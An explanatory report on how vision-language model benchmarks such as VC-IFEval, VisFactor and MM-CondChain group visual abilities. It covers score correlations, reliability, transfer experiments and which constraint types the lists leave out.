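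The marking method can also make scores on unrelated tasks correlate. A Qwen model wrote most of the reference answers in Gabburo and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen models outscored other models of the same size by an average of 8.7 points on tasks marked against those references, but by only 2.7 points on the two tasks marked in other ways. Part of the larger advantage probably comes from Qwen models writing in a style similar to the references.

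VC-IFEval has a similar weakness. A model answers all of an item's constraints in one response, and GPT-4o grades them all. A model that writes long, thorough responses may do better on every constraint type because it is less likely to leave something out. Scores on the ten types could then correlate strongly even if the visual abilities behind them were separate.

Sometimes two scores measure nearly the same thing by design. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) gives small models seven scores, including one for answering single questions and one for answering several questions at once. These two scores correlated at 0.95 across 42 models, and the researchers state that they do not claim the seven scores are independent.

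### Reasons for low correlations

*Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities* (2025) covers five abilities, including mental rotation and spatial orientation. Every correlation between two abilities was below 0.4, which the researchers took as evidence that each ability is basic and separate. But random noise in the scores can also produce low correlations.

The effect of noise depends on how much models really differ. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If two categories have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then:

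observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Suppose two VC-IFEval types test exactly the same ability, so their true correlation is 1. With 180 verdicts per type and scores near 67%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The standard deviation in the table is that of the models' true scores.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
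| 10 points | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 points | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two measures of the same ability could therefore correlate below 0.4 if the models were close enough in ability. Noise could also explain part of Zhang and colleagues' result for MMBench. If the 50 strongest models have similar scores, small random differences will change their ranks and make the categories look more independent than they are.

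A small test can still be reliable if models' scores differ a lot. Where2Place has only 100 items, but scores on it vary so widely that Navasardyan and Davtyan could predict them well from the other benchmarks. RealWorldQA, a set of spatial questions about real scenes, was the hardest to predict. It has 765 items, so chance in which items were selected accounts for less than 4% of the variation in its scores. It may test something distinct, or developers may have used different prompts and marking rules when they ran it. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that their data can't show whether a benchmark tests something distinct or its scores are just noisy.

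A category can also correlate weakly with others because it contains irrelevant questions. Zhang and colleagues compared four visual maths benchmarks and found that MathVista had the lowest correlations with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were not traditional maths, and some were ordinary questions about pictures. After the researchers removed off-topic questions, MathVista's correlations with the other benchmarks increased considerably.

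Failure to follow instructions can have the same effect. In Gabburo and colleagues' tests, a small text-reading model called dots.ocr scored 75.6 on transcription but 0.3 on picking out named entities, such as people and places. It had answered every request in its own page-layout format, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that reading a name and recognising it as a name are separate abilities.

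### Training on one category and testing the others

Training a model on one category and testing it on another can separate some of these explanations. The model's score on the second category should usually improve if the two share an ability, but should change little if they correlate only because good models tend to be good at both.

Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, ran this experiment with 13 of BLINK's 14 tasks. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on one task at a time and tested each version on all 13, repeating the process with four random seeds. They measured each change as a share of the possible improvement:

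(score after − score before) / (highest possible score − score before)

For example, if the highest possible score is 95%, an increase from 90% to 93% counts as 0.60, while an increase from 40% to 50% counts as 0.18. This makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare, but it magnifies small changes near the highest possible score. If that score is 100%, a drop from 98% to 97% counts as −0.5.

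Training on one task often improved or worsened performance on others. In the largest model, nine of the 13 tasks formed a group in which training on any one improved performance on the rest. The largest such groups in the two smaller models had only three or four tasks. The largest model also had a group of four tasks in which training on any one worsened performance on the rest. These results count against treating BLINK's tasks as 13 separate abilities, and they suggest that how separate the tasks are depends on the model.

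The experiment doesn't rule out the shared format as an explanation. BLINK's questions are multiple-choice, so training on any of the tasks could make a model better at choosing between options. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers might reveal different patterns.

Two other training studies suggest that text reading is fairly separate from spatial perception. In *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), models learned to produce images, for example by solving jigsaws or filling in missing parts. Counting and three-dimensional relations improved after training on the widest range of these tasks, but text reading did not improve significantly after any of them.

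Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, trained three models on 10,000 generated images with questions about depth, viewpoint, colour and similar matters, but not about reading text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on CV-Bench's three-dimensional questions, while its score on OCRBench, a text-reading test, barely changed (82.7% to 82.4%). This is only modest evidence of separate abilities, because training can fail to carry over even between tests of similar things. The model's score on BLINK, which includes depth and spatial relations, also barely changed (48.1% to 47.9%).

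A similar experiment could test the boundaries between VC-IFEval's types. Researchers would train copies of one model on different types of constraint, plus a control copy on output constraints alone. These invented results show one possible outcome.

| Training data | Change in counting score | Change in comparative score |
|---|---|---|
| Counting constraints | +10 points | +6 points |
| Comparative constraints | +1 point | +10 points |
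| Output constraints only | +1 point | +1 point |

Here, learning to count helps with comparison, perhaps because many comparisons include a counting step, but learning to compare hardly helps with counting. The control makes it unlikely that the six-point gain comes only from following instructions more carefully. Testing the same copies on multiple-choice questions would show whether the gain depends on the answer format.

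VC-IFEngine could supply the training data, but researchers would first have to label each composite constraint with every type it involves. If the comparative set included many constraints like the one about the crowd, the model would also learn counting from it, and researchers could no longer separate the effect of training on comparison from the effect of training on counting.

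## What do the lists leave out?

Even if VC-IFEval's ten types measured ten separate abilities, the list could still miss others. One way to check for gaps is to compare it with tests psychologists designed for people. The Factor-Referenced Cognitive Test, from 1976, has 72 short subtests, each aimed at one narrow ability, or factor.

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* turns 20 of these subtests into a benchmark called VisFactor. The researchers left out subtests that require drawing or listening, and 45 that a model could do from text alone. The remaining 20 cover ten factors in four groups: spatial tasks, perception, memory and reasoning.

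### Abilities with no place in the ten types

Random guessing would have earned 22.5% in the original format, so the researchers split or grouped the questions. For a question with five options, the model gets a separate yes-or-no question about each option and must answer all five correctly, which random guessing does about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Across the 20 subtests, changes like this cut the chance level to 2.9%.

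GPT-5.5 did best of the 39 models, with 55.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0%. University students averaged 78.8% under the same rules. GPT-4o, the judge in VC-IFEval, scored 21.4%.

| Task | Students | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a figure hidden in a pattern | 56.7% | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Name an object from a broken outline | 55.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Read a partly erased word | 76.7% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
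| Recognise a shape after rotation | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Predict the holes in folded and punched paper | 63.3% | 80.0% (on new items of similar difficulty) | 80.0% |
| Follow a path through crossing lines | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The erased word could count as text reading, and rotation as a spatial constraint. The other tasks have no obvious place in VC-IFEval's list. But both models did better than the students on hidden patterns and paper folding, so models aren't always weak in the categories the list leaves out.

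These scores also depend heavily on difficulty. In a harder test of hidden figures, GPT-5.5 found 94% of the figures on small grids, 25% on grids of the usual size and 6% on larger ones.

The memory subtest suggests that the models rely on things they can name. A model sees a set of pictures, each paired with a number, and has to give the number for one of them. With 80 pairs, GPT-4.1 got 93% right when the pictures showed everyday objects, but 33% when they were patterns of lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 86% to 10%. VC-IFEval's examples are mostly about nameable things such as chairs, colours and crowds, so they would rarely expose this weakness.

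*KidVis* (2026), which also draws on tests for people, lists six visual abilities: concentration, tracking, discrimination, memory, spatial perception and closure (which includes completing a broken outline). The overlap with VisFactor suggests that tracking and closure are real omissions from VC-IFEval. However, KidVis and VisFactor come from the same tradition of factor analysis in psychology, so they are not independent evidence.

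Two tests of the same ability can also give very different results. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on following lines through crossings in the BabyVision benchmark. On VisFactor's path subtest it scored 3.1%, the same as guessing. VisFactor marks where lines join, and models often miss the difference between a join and a plain crossing, so they may be failing more because of this convention than because they can't follow a line.

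Mental rotation gives more consistent results. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), scores on 90-degree rotations ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. On *SpatialViz-Bench*, a test of rotation, folding and similar skills, people score about 82% and models score far lower, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

### VisFactor beside other benchmarks

VisFactor's overall scores have a correlation of only 0.02 with scores on OCRBench v2, the text-reading benchmark, but the correlation for one factor, perceptual speed, is 0.93. VisFactor measures that factor with a single subtest, in which a model decides whether pictures are identical. The paper presents such contrasts as evidence that the factors are distinct, but notes that some of the samples are relatively small.

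| Models in the comparison | 95% range for a correlation of 0.02 | 95% range for a correlation of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.89 | 0.27 to nearly 1 |
| 10 | −0.62 to 0.64 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| 20 | −0.43 to 0.46 | 0.83 to 0.97 |

With only five models, the two correlations could be the same. Comparing ten factors with 13 benchmarks also produces 130 correlations, so a few will be very high by chance. The overall correlation with MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, is −0.49. Better vision probably doesn't make a model worse at this test, so the negative correlation more likely comes from the choice of models.

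The newest model in the paper is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. GPT-5.1 had scored 30.2% only five months earlier, so later models may be well ahead. Evidence from other tests is mixed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not solve, but that their geometric reasoning is still on a par with young children's. Gemini 4 Neon reached 94.0% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* in November 2026, but that is a different test and doesn't show whether the model could name an object from a broken outline.

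### Negation and absence

VC-IFEval has no type for negation, although its example about pedestrians excludes vehicles and buildings. Absence is also hard to check, because a model has to search the whole café photograph to confirm that it has no dog, but can stop searching as soon as it finds one.

VisFactor includes a small test of negation. In three subtests, the model judges opposite statements, such as "A matches B" and "A differs from B". Exactly one must be true, so a model that gives both the same answer contradicts itself. A model that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time.

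| Model | Contradictions: shapes | Contradictions: maps | Contradictions: cubes | Cube questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 26.6% | 25.0% | 2.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The strongest models handle this kind of negation fairly well, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer whatever the statement.

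The last column also shows a problem with VisFactor's chance level. Each cube question asks whether two drawings could show the same cube, and the model must judge four versions of the statement correctly. The paper puts chance at 6.25% (0.5⁴), which assumes a separate guess each time. But all four answers follow from one judgement, so a model that guesses once whether the cubes match and answers consistently will get all four right half the time. With only 42 questions, GPT-5.5's 57.1% isn't clearly better than 50%, while students scored 98.3%.

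"Differs" is also an easy form of negation, because the model is shown both figures. CounterCount, where models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, comes closer to testing for absence.

### Questions the image cannot answer

If someone asks what colour the dog's collar is in the café photograph, the correct response is that there is no dog. VC-IFEval has no category for such questions, though TDIUC had one in 2017. Models often fail them. Zhou, Wu and Chang found this with questions about text, although prompting GPT-5 to check before answering helped greatly.

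When an image contains no dog, VC-IFEval's scoring could even penalise the correct response, because "There is no dog" doesn't satisfy "Describe the dog". A benchmark therefore needs separate marking rules for these questions. It also needs ordinary questions, so that a model can't do well by always refusing. In this invented example, only the model that does well on both kinds of question gets a high harmonic mean.

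| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 90% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Checks first | 60% | 90% | 75% | 72% |

### Chained conditions

In VC-IFEval, a model that misses one constraint can still meet the other five. Many practical instructions are less forgiving because each check determines what to do next. Here is an example for the café photograph:

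1. If the van is white and has stopped, go to step 2. Otherwise, give the colour of the bicycle.
2. If the woman's coat is green and she is walking towards the camera, count the blue chairs. Otherwise, transcribe the sign.

The correct answer is "three". If step 1 said "grey" instead of "white", it would be "red".

*MM-CondChain* (2026) has 975 pairs of instructions like these, for photographs, charts and sequences of screenshots. Every condition is true in the first instruction of each pair. The second has a small change that makes one condition false, so the model should stop early and answer a different question. The table gives results for photographs. Path F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of instruction.

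| Model | All conditions true | One condition false | Path F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 45.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 33.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 55.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95.5% | 20.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 12.8% | 22.2% |

If the models' errors were random, the version with a false condition should be easier, because it ends sooner and requires fewer correct checks. Most models did much worse on it, so they apparently tend to treat conditions as met. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite tendency.

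Longer chains were harder. When the maximum length rose from two conditions to six, Gemini 3 Flash's Path F1 fell from 70.7% to 47.2%. Making each condition more complicated without changing the length of the chain had a similar effect.

A program checks the logic of every condition, but only against facts that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from the image. If Gemini misread a colour, the answer key could contain the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro also has the highest overall score, 53.3%, and its role in extracting the facts may have given it a small advantage. The other models tested date from early 2026 or earlier.

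### When the picture changes

A model that recognises a red bicycle in the middle of a photograph should also recognise it near the edge, farther away or at dusk. VC-IFEval can't test this, because it doesn't repeat a constraint with an altered version of the same image.

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced V2R-Bench, which varies an object's position, size, orientation and background. In two basic tasks, a model identifies an object from 90 classes or an arrow's direction from eight options. GPT-4o scored highest of the 21 models on most measures, but it identified only 27% to 32% of the objects and 70% to 80% of the arrow directions. The models were generally more accurate near the edges of an image than in the centre.

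V2R-Bench also scores robustness, partly by how little accuracy varies. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in two positions and 50% in two others. The standard deviation is 20 points, so its consistency is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. A model that is always wrong gets a perfect consistency of 1, because its accuracy never varies. Phi3-Vision has a robustness score of 100 for rotated objects but an accuracy of 1.8%, barely above guessing.

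The published results may also contain errors. InternVL-Mono and LLaMA 3.2 11B, two unrelated models, have identical accuracies on all eight measures, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Perceptual constancy is the tendency to see an object's properties as stable when conditions change. People see a white van in shadow as white, even though its image is grey. This affects ordinary attribute constraints, because the correct answer for the van's colour is white even when its pixels are grey.

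*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models with 253 experiments on colour, size and shape. Models did best on shape, where most scored 60% to 80%. On colour, their scores clustered at 40% to 50% and 70% to 80%. People did better than the models on all three, though GPT-4V came fairly close.

The human scores come from only seven students. Sun and colleagues also rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of the participants answered correctly, which made a high human score almost certain. The models are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the study gives a better reason to test for constancy than to conclude that current models lack it.

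### Constraints that nobody states

VC-IFEval states every constraint it checks, but people often leave some unstated. For example, a user who asks a model to change the café sign to OPEN TILL 8 may not mention that the sign's reflection in the wet road has to change too.

*Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) tests whether models notice such consequences. It has 461 requests to edit text in an image, with 776 unstated constraints of 19 types. In one example, a poster advertises 50% off and a price of $50. If the discount changes to 30%, the price should become $70, because the original price was $100. The models have to identify what else must change and why, but they don't edit the image.

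| What four models received, besides the image and request | Average share of constraints found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An instruction to look for further changes | 62% |
| A checklist of the 19 types | 76% |
| The reason for each further change, without its location | 78% |
| The constraints themselves | 94% |

The 94% is not surprising, since the models were given the answers. They also rejected 90.5% of the false constraints that Gui planted in a separate test, so they weren't accepting everything. Three people found an average of 67% of the constraints in a sample of 100 cases, so some are hard to spot.

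The checklist result suggests that a list of categories can also serve as a reminder of what to look for. But this measure doesn't penalise false alarms, and a model that works through 19 types may propose many unnecessary changes. In a smaller experiment, telling models to look for further changes didn't improve their edit plans. The plans scored 68% with the instruction, 70% without it and 99% with the correct constraints.

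A model could meet all six stated constraints in VC-IFEval for every image without having to notice an unstated one. Adding more constraint types to the list would not fix this gap. To test whether models notice unstated constraints, the benchmark would need items whose instructions leave out a constraint that the judge still scores.

### Does a list for everyday instructions need laboratory tasks?

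VC-IFEval tests instruction following, and few people ask a model to find a figure in a tangle of lines, so it makes sense to leave out hidden figures and paper folding. VisFactor suggests that weak basic vision may cause failures in robotics and safety-critical work, but doesn't test this. A model that scores 5% on broken outlines can still describe an ordinary street well.

The argument is weaker when an everyday task depends on the same ability. Counting chairs, for example, can require recognising one that is mostly behind a table. Researchers could check whether models that often fail to recognise objects from broken outlines also miss more partly hidden chairs. If they do, the laboratory test would help explain counting errors even if VC-IFEval never included it.

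Negation, unanswerable questions, chained conditions and changes in lighting are not just laboratory problems. "If a permission dialog appears, click Allow" is an ordinary instruction for a model that operates a computer. These four gaps also don't need types of their own, because each can apply to most of the existing types. Counting constraints for the café photograph could take these forms:

| Form | Constraint | Correct response |
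|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Count the blue chairs. | Three |
| Absence | Say whether there are no green chairs. | Correct, there are none |
| Unanswerable | Count the spots on the dog. | There is no dog |
| Chained | If there are more blue chairs than red ones, give the colour of the bicycle. Otherwise, transcribe the sign. | Red |
| Changed image | Count the blue chairs in a darker copy of the photograph. | Three |

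Using ten types in five forms would also make better use of a small benchmark. If VC-IFEval produces 1,800 verdicts, each type would keep its 180 and each form would have 360, whereas 14 separate types would have about 129 each.
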